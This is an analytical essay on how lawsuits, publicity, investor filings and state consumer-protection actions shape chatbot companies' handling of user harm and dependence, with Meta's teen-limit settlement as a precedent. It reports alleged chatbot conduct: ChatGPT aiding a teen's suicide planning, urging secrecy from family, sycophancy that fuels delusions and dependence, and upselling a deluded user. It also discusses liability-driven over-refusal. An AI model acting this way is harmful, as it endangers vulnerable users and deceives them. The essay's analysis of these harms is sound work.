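Both companies responded more quickly to publicity than to the deaths. Character.AI announced its October 2024 changes about eight months after Setzer died, but within a day of his mother's lawsuit. Raine died more than four months before his parents sued and OpenAI published its August plans. These delays don't show that either company ignored a death, since it may not have known about the death until the family or a lawyer contacted it.

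Some of the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Character.AI announced its December 2024 measures three days after the Texas lawsuit. If a company faces two lawsuits in a year, a randomly chosen day has about a 2% chance of falling on the day of either lawsuit or in the three days after it. OpenAI made the connection explicit on the day the Raines sued, writing that it had planned to describe its work after its next major update but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to share more immediately.

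This shows that publicity affects when companies make announcements. A company that has worked on a safeguard for a year may announce it in the week of a lawsuit because reporters are calling. The lawsuit may also have made the company finish the work sooner or choose a stricter version. Dates alone can't show whether it did, but internal budgets and schedules could.

By late 2025, moreover, bad news was so frequent that almost any announcement would have followed some of it. If major stories arrive at random at a rate of 12 a year, the chance that at least one has appeared in the past 30 days is

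1 − *e*^(−12 × 30/365) ≈ 63%.

With six stories a year, the figure is still 39%. So when a company adds a safeguard a few weeks after a story, the timing is weak evidence that the story caused it.

### Evidence against the critics

OpenAI began training its models to handle talk of self-harm in early 2023, before any of the deaths in the tables. This is good evidence against the view that the company acts only after a scandal, but weaker evidence against the view that it concentrates on harms that could cause one. Suicide was an obvious danger, and a company that cared only about its reputation would have started there too.

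OpenAI's August 2025 break reminders are a better counterexample. They came about three weeks before the Raine lawsuit and applied to anyone whose session ran long enough. A company that wanted only to prevent suicides would hardly have started with break reminders, although OpenAI had already faced bad publicity that summer over reports about delusions.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases, which had long covered suicide and self-harm. The decision to test for emotional reliance is harder to explain by fear of bad press alone. Attached users may be among the most likely to renew their subscriptions, so OpenAI had some financial reason not to look for attachment. However, several families had accused ChatGPT of encouraging dependence, so reducing it could lower legal risk. OpenAI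 didn't announce a minimum score for releasing a model, and a chatbot could pass all the tests and still make every small decision for Owen.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is more ambiguous. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. In February 2026 OpenAI removed the model again and did not reverse the decision when users protested. It had said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that meant 0.1% of 50 million subscribers, and all of them cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would lose $12 million a year, a tiny share of its revenue. By then GPT-4o also featured in many of the lawsuits. OpenAI upset its most attached users when there were few of them and the model had become a liability, but companies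 also retire old models for purely technical reasons.

Character.AI probably gave up more. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that fewer than 10% of its users reported being under 18, but ending open-ended chat for them took the main product away from an entire age group, including many teenagers who had come to no obvious harm. The company acted under pressure from lawsuits and politicians, which suggests that such pressure can outweigh a real loss of usage when the users are children.

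In its research on disempowerment, mentioned in the first section, Anthropic studied reliance that would never make the news. It grades reliance from mild to severe and distinguishes someone who asks Claude "should I send this now?" from someone who delegates every decision, which is close to the difference between Owen now and Owen in a few years. Such research could embarrass the company that publishes it, so it is evidence that companies sometimes look for mild harm voluntarily. But Anthropic has less to lose than OpenAI if ordinary consumers use its chatbot less. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* describes Anthropic's growth as mostly corporate.

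### Whether ordinary users benefited too

Publicity about severe cases could also have helped Owen indirectly. Parental controls don't apply to him, but changes to the default model do. OpenAI said that, compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5 was less sycophantic, avoided unhealthy emotional reliance better, and gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies. Training a model to challenge one user's delusion may also make it more likely to tell another user that a business plan is weak.

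Even a small side effect on mild harm could matter. In the earlier break-even example, users lose 45,000 years of well-being to severe harm and another 45,000 to mild harm. A new model that removed half of the severe harm would save 22,500 years. If it also removed a tenth of the mild harm, it would save another 4,500.

However, there is little sign of such a benefit in everyday advice. If publicity about delusions had made models more even-handed in general, newer models should favour the user's initial leaning less than older ones do, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no such decline. They compared first replies, so they could have missed improvements in long or emotional conversations, where OpenAI focused much of its work. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer, and in October it estimated that its latest models were more than 95%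 reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. Owen asks one short question at a time, so improvements in long conversations don't help him.

Mildly dependent users benefited most clearly when Character.AI banned open-ended chat for teenagers. Severe cases prompted the pressure for the ban, but it applied equally to teenagers who just spent more time with characters than they would have liked. It also took the feature away from teenagers who enjoyed it without any problem.

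### What companies tell investors

Before an American company first sells shares to the public, it must file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to its investors. The listed risks help show which harms a company expects to cost it money, although lawyers write them broadly to protect it from lawsuits. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Its risk section had 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

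Much of the risk disclosure in Anthropic's SEC filing concerned disasters, including dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged its safeguards were incomplete and that people had got around them before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that the harm from a catastrophic incident could be too large for any one insurer, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry, to cover.

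*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Each company therefore has a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, and none bears the full cost of its own scandals. If a death costs the company responsible $5 million and its competitors $3 million, the company has no financial reason to count the $3 million when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

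User dependence is not among the risks in Ortutay's account or the ten main takeaways that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drew from a close reading of the filing. It may well appear somewhere in a filing this long, but evidently not prominently enough for either writer to pick it out.

Other companies' filings show a similar emphasis. SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok and went public in June 2026, warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could harm its reputation. The warning listed explicit images, misinformation and abusive content, all of which people can screenshot, but did not mention dependence. When Facebook went public in 2012, the first risk in its filing was that users might leave or use the site less. Meta's recent annual reports do discuss claims of "social media addiction", because people have sued the company over it.

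This is mostly because these documents must cover threats to shareholders, and a dependent user who keeps renewing isn't one unless a court or regulator imposes costs on the company for that dependence. In the first section's terms, a filing describes *p*, the cost to the company, and can leave out *h*, the harm to the user. Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar objection in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* and argues that AI needs a second prospectus, for the public.

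Anthropic's filing is also a weak test of what a consumer chatbot company would disclose. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT (MediaPost). OpenAI's filing will be more informative, but the company submitted its draft confidentially in June (Law360, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*). By late October, observers expected OpenAI to go public in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

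## What chatbot lawsuits make companies pay for

A successful lawsuit makes a company pay for harm to a user. American injury law can do this when a user dies, but it is poorly suited to mild dependence. Consumer-protection law, which several states now use against OpenAI, could cover both.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The details vary by state, but someone who sues over an injury generally has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it acted carelessly or sold a defective product, that this caused the injury, and that the injury is one for which courts award money (damages). Suppose Ruth dies and her family sues, and Owen sues as well.

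Companies generally have a duty to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable physical injury. OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, so it would struggle to argue that Ruth's danger was unforeseeable. Courts are much more reluctant to recognise a duty to protect people from purely emotional or financial harm, which is the only kind Owen has suffered.

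Ruth's family could then argue that the company was negligent, perhaps because it rushed its safety tests. Or they could argue that the chatbot was defective, in which case the company may be liable even if it was careful. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on two common tests of a defective design. A product can fail because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its dangers outweigh its benefits. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person plausibly fails both. Owen's chatbot answers his questions sensibly, as most consumers would expect. His lawyer could propose a safer design in which the chatbot first asks for Owen's view, but would have to convince a jury that a chatbot without this feature is unreasonably dangerous.

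Even Ruth's family would have difficulty proving causation, because they must show that she would probably have lived if the chatbot had responded properly. She was already in danger, and courts have often treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are not responsible. But the family would have a transcript of her last night as evidence, while Owen would have thousands of harmless transcripts, and the company could blame his indecision on his temperament, job or age.

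Good statistics might not help him either. Suppose 10% of people become unusually indecisive over a few years without a chatbot and 15% do with one. Among a million users, 150,000 will become indecisive, 50,000 of them because of the chatbot. Without other evidence, there is only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused any particular user's indecisiveness. Civil courts normally require proof that a cause is more likely than not, so all 150,000 could lose, including the 50,000 who were harmed.

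Finally, a bereaved family can claim for losses such as the income the dead person would have earned. Owen finds it harder to decide what to cook, but courts don't award damages for that, and he has no diagnosis, medical bills or lost wages.

### Why small losses rarely reach court

Injury lawyers in the United States usually take about a third of what their client wins and nothing if the client loses. Even if Owen could prove every element of his claim and show that he had lost $100, a third of that would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time.

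A class action is meant to solve this problem by letting one person sue on behalf of everyone with essentially the same claim. But a court must first certify the class, which usually requires that the questions its members share outweigh those that differ between them. Dependence varies widely between people, so certification would be unlikely.

In the invented example below, one death and 100,000 small losses cause the same total harm. The lawsuit over the death and the class action over the small losses each have a 40% chance of success if a court hears them, but the class action has only a 10% chance of being certified, so its overall chance of success is 4%.

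| | One death | 100,000 separate claims | One class action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Chance of success | 40% | 40% each, but almost nobody sues | 4% |
| Company's expected liability | $4m | About $0 | $400,000 |
| Lawyer's expected fee | $1.3m | $13 per claim | $133,000 |

If each of the large cases costs $500,000 to run, a lawyer will take the death case and refuse the class action. The company's expected liability for the small losses then falls from $400,000 to almost nothing. A lawyer will take the class action only if the chance of certification exceeds 37.5%.

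Even if class certification were certain, the company's expected liability would rise to only $40 per user. In the first section's example, the company breaks even on helping Owen at exactly that amount. Companies can also reduce the risk of class actions through their terms of use. OpenAI's terms have required American users to take most disputes to individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator replaces the court.

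Class actions are more practical when a company treats everyone alike. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children proposed one in October 2026 over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. If a company collects data from every child in the same way, the children have similar claims. A class action over dependence may be less practical because each user's history may be different.

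### Private suits over deaths and delusions

The first major test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, brought in federal court in Florida. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. At that early stage, she declined to hold that the output was speech. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed.

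This distinction could matter for Owen. A feature that pressures people to stay looks like part of the design, but sensible advice about whether to accept an invitation looks much more like the expression of an idea. The company's best defence might therefore be that Owen is complaining about ordinary, lawful advice.

Judge Conway's decision was a preliminary ruling by one trial court, and other courts don't have to follow it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Because the terms are undisclosed, other companies can't use the settlement to estimate what they might have to pay over a similar death.

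In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death and write a note. They quote his conversations with ChatGPT, a kind of evidence that Owen lacks. In one, according to passages reproduced in Florida's complaint, ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving a sign of his plan where his family might find it and stop him.

OpenAI disputed causation in much of its answer, filed in November 2025. The company said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Whether that law covers text written by a company's own model is disputed.

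Many other plaintiffs have followed the Raines. California has coordinated many of the suits against OpenAI in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. This lets one judge handle the questions the cases share. Unlike the members of a class action, each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on December 1.

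The newer suits also concern severe harm. Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three in October 2026. One is about Mathias Habib, who killed himself at 15 after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversations left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT made users dependent and that this dependence led to delusions, injury and death. Under this theory, a user who became dependent but suffered no further harm would have nothing to claim for.

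Lawsuits over deaths don't always involve emotional attachment to a chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication keeping her alive. They accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

OpenAI has a stronger defence when a user harms someone else. In litigation over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has asked a federal court to reject the company's First Amendment defence.

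In November 2026, the families suing OpenAI in California were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. If each of the 33 suits had the $4 million expected liability in the table, OpenAI's total expected liability would be $132 million, before any punitive damages, which courts can add for especially bad conduct.

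### What Florida alleges

State attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public without representing an injured person. Oregon's has asked for far more than $132 million.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, making ten claims. Four accuse OpenAI of unfair, unconscionable or deceptive business practices, and the others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If it succeeded, executives at other companies would have reason to worry about losing their own money as well as their shareholders' money.

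Most of the vivid examples involve suicide, murder or delusions. But Florida comes closer than the private plaintiffs to describing Owen. It accuses OpenAI of offering "features that promote compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use", and lists addiction and cognitive decline among the dangers it says the company failed to disclose. In its defective-design claim, the state argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to cause addiction or cognitive decline in teenagers.

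Some of the evidence for these milder harms is weak. Florida cites Fang and colleagues' finding that longer use is linked to loneliness, but this is only a correlation. The state also cites an MIT Media Lab study in which 83% of people who had written with AI could not remember a passage they had just produced. Forgetting an essay that a chatbot largely wrote is not a medical injury, and it doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to write one.

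Florida also alleges a financial motive. It argues that ChatGPT's agreeable manner prolongs conversations, which gives OpenAI more training data and leads people to buy more expensive subscriptions. Its main example is Allan Brooks. ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a great mathematical discovery and told him that he would need a paid plan to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. But one upgrade during a delusion can't show how dependence affects renewals among millions of users.

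In September, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before any trial. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from third parties. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, lists both the lawsuit and the request as undecided.

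### The other states' suits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states coordinated the eight complaints and prepared them with the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in them. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They also object to its collection of children's data, much as states did in the litigation Meta settled in August.

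Most of the harms they cite are physical or could lead to physical injury, such as violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and delusions. Bernard and Hendrix also mention bad tax advice and weaker critical thinking. The states treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion mostly as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating people to increase engagement and make them dependent.

Dependence is useful to the states' lawyers because a jury that believes OpenAI wanted people to trust and return to the chatbot may be more willing to blame the company when someone follows the chatbot's advice and dies. Arizona's complaint goes somewhat further. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that the state challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, and alleges that it sometimes discouraged minors from telling their families what they had told the chatbot.

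Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that the eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Such an order could matter more to Owen than a payment would, because it could change the product for every user in a state. Some of the states also want to restrict self-improving AI models, which has little to do with Ruth or Owen.

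Oregon filed its own suit on November 17, asking for at least $2.035 billion. That is about 15 times the invented $132 million for the California cases, and roughly $480 per Oregon resident. The figure is Oregon's demand, not an estimate of what OpenAI will pay. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific Oregon incident had prompted the suit and pointed instead to incidents around the country.

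An injury claim would fail immediately without an injured person. Oregon can proceed without one because it accuses OpenAI of violating a consumer-protection law by misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. The state's announcement, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), also says the app's human-like manner makes children emotionally dependent, but it puts suicide and self-harm first.

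### How consumer-protection law can add up small harms

Under Florida's consumer-protection law, a company that wilfully uses an unfair or deceptive practice can owe up to $10,000 for each violation. The penalty depends on what the company did, so the state doesn't have to find Owen, persuade him to sue or calculate his losses, which were the main obstacles that made his injury claim hopeless.

How much the company pays depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose a company misled 100,000 subscribers about how habit-forming its chatbot was. If the court treats the whole advertising campaign as one violation, the maximum penalty is $10,000, or 10 cents per subscriber. If it counts each subscriber as a separate violation, the maximum is $1 billion. If the state has a 40% chance of winning, a penalty of $100 per subscriber, or 1% of that $1 billion maximum, would give the company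 an expected cost of $40 per subscriber, the break-even figure from the first section.

A state must still prove that the practice was illegal. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default, a specific claim that states can challenge. A company that never promised Owen he would stay good at making decisions has not clearly deceived him, although a state could argue that it should have warned him.

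An unfairness claim might fit Owen's case better, because it doesn't require a false statement. Under one test that Florida quotes, the injury must be substantial, not reasonably avoidable by consumers, and not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The US Federal Trade Commission uses a similar test, and under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. In principle, then, the law can add up small harms across most users.

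The rest of the test is harder to satisfy. OpenAI could reply that Owen can avoid the harm by closing the app, and that he gets good advice from it. A state would need evidence that people have trouble stopping, perhaps from an experiment like the one in which Allcott and colleagues offered social media users a tool for limiting their use. It would also help to challenge a particular feature, such as one that flatters people or keeps them talking when they try to leave, because that feature may have few benefits even though ChatGPT as a whole has enormous ones.

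States can also sue to take a company's profits. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky is seeking penalties, a permanent injunction, and Character.AI's profits. Suppose the company in the first section's example faced a 40% chance of having to give up the $30 it earned from each dependent user. Its expected cost would rise by $12 per dependent user, even if nobody could measure the harm. A court would still have to decide how much of the profit came from the illegal practice.

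OpenAI disputes the states' description of its product. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, that no system could be perfect, and that states should adopt policies for the whole industry instead of singling out one company. The last point has some merit, because if only OpenAI had to make its chatbot less habit-forming, some users might switch to a competitor's.

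### What companies may do to avoid liability

A company that wants to avoid paying damages will look for the cheapest way to reduce its legal risk, which may not be the best way to reduce harm. The most obvious option is to show a crisis message whenever someone sounds distressed.

Suppose that one missed crisis in 1,000 ends in a death that the message would have prevented. With the figures in the table, each missed crisis costs society $10,000 and the company $4,000. Suppose also that an unnecessary message costs society $5, mostly because it interrupts a helpful conversation, but costs the company only $1 in lost goodwill. Society should then accept up to 2,000 unnecessary messages to catch one crisis, but the company will accept up to 4,000. Some people who wanted to talk about a bad day will get a telephone number instead. (Anyone who puts the harm of a death at $20 million should be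 happy with the company's limit.)

Refusals can have a similar drawback. After the epilepsy lawsuit, a cautious company might stop its chatbot from answering questions about changing medication. That could save a life, but it could also turn away someone who wants help preparing questions for their doctor. Crisis messages and refusals also don't help Owen, because he asks about dinner.

Age checks respond directly to the states' complaints, and they may protect many teenagers from both severe and mild harm. However, a company that could identify every minor perfectly would remove much of its legal risk without changing anything for adults. That would not help Owen if he is 19. Badly designed protections may not help minors much either. OPB reported that, according to Oregon, the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026, are easy to bypass, and the product did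 not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders.

In its reply to the states, OpenAI cited parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. A company can easily describe such features to a judge, whether or not they reduce dependence. It will have more trouble getting legal credit for a chatbot that gradually helps people make their own decisions, because there is no agreed way to measure that.

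A warning label might be even cheaper. Telling users that a chatbot could be habit-forming would weaken any claim that the company had deceived them. Owen would probably agree with the warning and keep asking the chatbot what to cook.

Liability could also discourage companies from studying mild dependence, because a company that measures how many users are dependent and then decides not to act may be creating evidence against itself. In its complaint, Florida quotes OpenAI's admission that the April 2025 update had made ChatGPT too supportive and "disingenuous". ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York's attorney general has demanded the company's documents on engagement and retention. But a court could still penalise a company that avoided this research, because under Florida's law a violation counts as wilful if the company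 should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

Plaintiffs blame sycophancy for delusions and deaths, so the lawsuits give companies a reason to reduce it. Owen's chatbot may also become more willing to tell him that his message to his sister is rude. If it then writes him a better one, he will probably ask for help with the next message too.

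## What made social media companies limit ordinary overuse

Years before Facebook agreed to limit anyone's time on it, the company had evidence that millions of people struggled to control their use. The limits its parent company, Meta, accepted apply to ordinary teenagers, including those who have not been harmed, so they are the closest precedent for a rule that might cover someone like Owen.

### What Facebook knew

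In November 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. About one in eight users in the company's surveys reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. This implied more than 360 million of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, according to The Week's *Facebook negatively impacts sleep, work, relationships for about 1 in 8 users*. The estimated share was about 10% in the United States and about 25% in India and the Philippines. Users also thought the problem was worse on Facebook than on any other large platform.

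Many of these people were probably worse off than Owen, since losing sleep is more serious than feeling uneasy about what to cook. But the problem was too common to count as a rare emergency. The share of Facebook users who reported it was more than 80 times the share of ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning.

A Facebook well-being team suggested ways to reduce compulsive use, and the company adopted only some of them, Diario de Los Andes reported. The Journal wrote that these included optional features that encouraged breaks and reduced notifications, and that Facebook disbanded the team in late 2019.

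Facebook accused the Journal of using its documents selectively, according to Onmanorama (2021), and pointed to the tools it offered for managing use. It also objected that problematic use is not the same as addiction. The objection is fair because the surveys relied on self-reports and could not show that Facebook had caused people's problems.

In 2019, three Facebook researchers, Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis, published *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, based on a survey of 20,000 users. They estimated that at most 3.1% of American users had a problem, which they defined as both a negative effect on their lives and a lack of control over their use. The stricter definition may explain much of the gap between this figure and the 10% in the leaked documents. People with a problem also rated Facebook as more valuable to them than other users did, so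 a company that only asked users how much they valued its product would have missed them.

Facebook sometimes accepted a fall in use. Fortune (2017) reported that the company planned to prioritize news from friends and discourage passive scrolling, after conceding that social media could harm mental health. In early 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that recent changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. That is about two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

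The change to its feed does not seem to have cost Facebook much money, since its revenue grew by 37% in 2018. Its motives were also mixed, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that employees had worried that people were commenting and sharing less, and hoped the new feed would reverse this. The episode is good evidence that a company will accept users spending less time on its platform now in exchange for engagement it expects to last, but weaker evidence that it will give up profit for its users' sake.

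### From the leak to the verdicts

Stronger limits came only after years of litigation. In October 2023, a group of states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that the company had designed features to encourage excessive use by children and teenagers, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13. The states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Thousands of families and school districts also sued Meta and other social media companies.

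PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that in March 2026 a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit over harm to one young user and awarded $6 million.

The New Mexico penalty was only $5,000 per violation, less than a thousandth of the Los Angeles award, but it applied to 75,000 violations. New Mexico had also accused Meta of exposing children to sexual predators, so the penalty does not show what overuse alone would cost. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm and limited under-18 accounts to 90 hours a month.

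In May, Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled the school districts' first test case before it reached a jury. The plaintiff was Breathitt County, a small rural district in Kentucky. The Independent's *Meta, TikTok settle bombshell case over children’s mental health crisis* (2026) described the case as one of about 1,200 similar ones. Meta agreed to pay $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube slightly more than $2 million, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in NE Herald. If every district received the same amount, the four companies would owe about $32 billion, though the first case may not be typical.

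The states' trial against Meta began in Oakland, California, on August 18, and the company settled eight days later. According to Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, Meta had warned that damages could exceed $1.4 trillion, close to its entire market value. A court was very unlikely to award that much, but even a 1% chance of losing $1.4 trillion, or a 10% chance of losing $140 billion, has an expected cost of $14 billion, which is more than the $12.2 billion that Meta guaranteed the states. By settling, Meta also avoided weeks of damaging testimony.

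### The limits for teenagers

Meta says it reached agreement with 52 attorneys general. The main settlement includes 51 of them, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas signed a separate deal. New Mexico had already won its own case, and Florida is still suing.

The table shows the main limits for users under 18 and how they would change if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accepted similar terms.

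| | Meta alone | If all three rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app, and two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| How long these limits last | Five years | Up to the full ten years |

Most of the settlement's other terms last ten years in either case. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the time limits, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

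The limits apply by default, and only a parent can loosen them. Meta must also show teenagers a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when their daily total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. It must mute most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and offer a feed without personalised recommendations. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes the prompts as a way to encourage "intentional use".

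Several activities don't count toward the two hours, including sending messages and watching videos that last at least 22 minutes. Meta can't suggest either to a teenager who has just reached the limit. It must also look for extra accounts belonging to the same person, so that a teenager can't get another two hours by opening a second account.

An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of attorneys general, will have access to the company's staff, data and internal documents. The auditor will produce five annual reports and publish a summary of each. If the auditor reports a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it.

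Unlike damages in an injury lawsuit, these limits apply to every teenager with an account in the states that signed, whether or not the apps have harmed them.

### How much Meta will pay

News reports gave the settlement's value as either $17.1 billion or about $18 billion. PPC Land's reading of the payment schedules explains most of the difference.

| | Guaranteed | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Ten annual payments to the states | $11.66bn | $16.68bn |
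| Settlement of older claims over Cambridge Analytica | $0.46bn | $0.46bn |
| Subtotal | $12.12bn | $17.14bn |
| States' legal costs | $0.08bn | $0.08bn |
| Total | $12.19bn | $17.21bn |

(Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The subtotals match the $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion that several states announced. Texas will receive more than $1 billion on top of this, bringing the maximum to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta also puts the total at about $18 billion and counts Texas among the attorneys general. But it divides the total into $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional, which don't match the schedules exactly.

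The settlement is large, but Meta can afford it. The guaranteed payments come to $1.17 billion a year, and Meta earned $59.4 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so each year's payment is less than two days' ad revenue. Rossini (2026) made a similar point about the settlement's size in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*. The limits on teenagers' time may well matter more to Meta than the money.

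### Why one company may refuse to act alone

The states will receive the last $5.02 billion, about 30% of the settlement money, only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar time limits and age checks. Any of them with annual profits above $10 billion must also pay the states at least as much as Meta's conditional payments. Meta's announcement mentions only TikTok and YouTube, but the settlement text also requires Snap to take part.

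Meta argues that limits on one app don't work well because teenagers "simply move to another". Losing those users would also hurt the company that acted first. Platformer, a technology newsletter, compared Meta's position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each earn $100 million a year from teenagers. A time limit costs a company $6 million in lost advertising but saves it $10 million in expected legal costs. If only one company sets a limit, some of its users move to the other, and it loses another $8 million of profit to that company. The table shows what each company earns.

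| | B sets a limit | B sets no limit |
|---|---|---|
| A sets a limit | A: $104m, B: $104m | A: $96m, B: $108m |
| A sets no limit | A: $108m, B: $96m | A: $100m, B: $100m |

Each company would earn $104 million if both set limits and $100 million if neither did. But if B sets a limit, A can earn $108 million by not setting one. If B doesn't set a limit, A earns $100 million without one and only $96 million with one. A is therefore better off not setting a limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

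More generally, let *s* be what a company saves from a limit minus the advertising revenue it loses, assuming no users leave for a rival. Let *d* be the profit it loses to a rival that has no limit. The companies gain from setting limits together if *s* is above zero, but each gains from setting one alone only if *s* is greater than *d*. In the example, *s* is $4 million and *d* is $8 million.

This argument excuses a company only if it would accept the limit once its rivals did. If the limit saved just $5 million in legal costs, *s* would be −$1 million, and both companies would refuse even if they could act together. That was probably closer to Facebook's position in 2019, when it had little reason to fear a large penalty for overuse. Competition may have made a limit less attractive, but Facebook had little to gain from one anyway, because most of the gain came later, from the lawsuits.

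The states could solve the problem in the example by imposing an extra cost of more than $4 million on any company that refuses. Meta's settlement gives them a strong reason to try, because they stand to receive another $5 billion if they succeed. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) calls this a "bounty" for imposing rules on Meta's competitors and says she has found no precedent for it.

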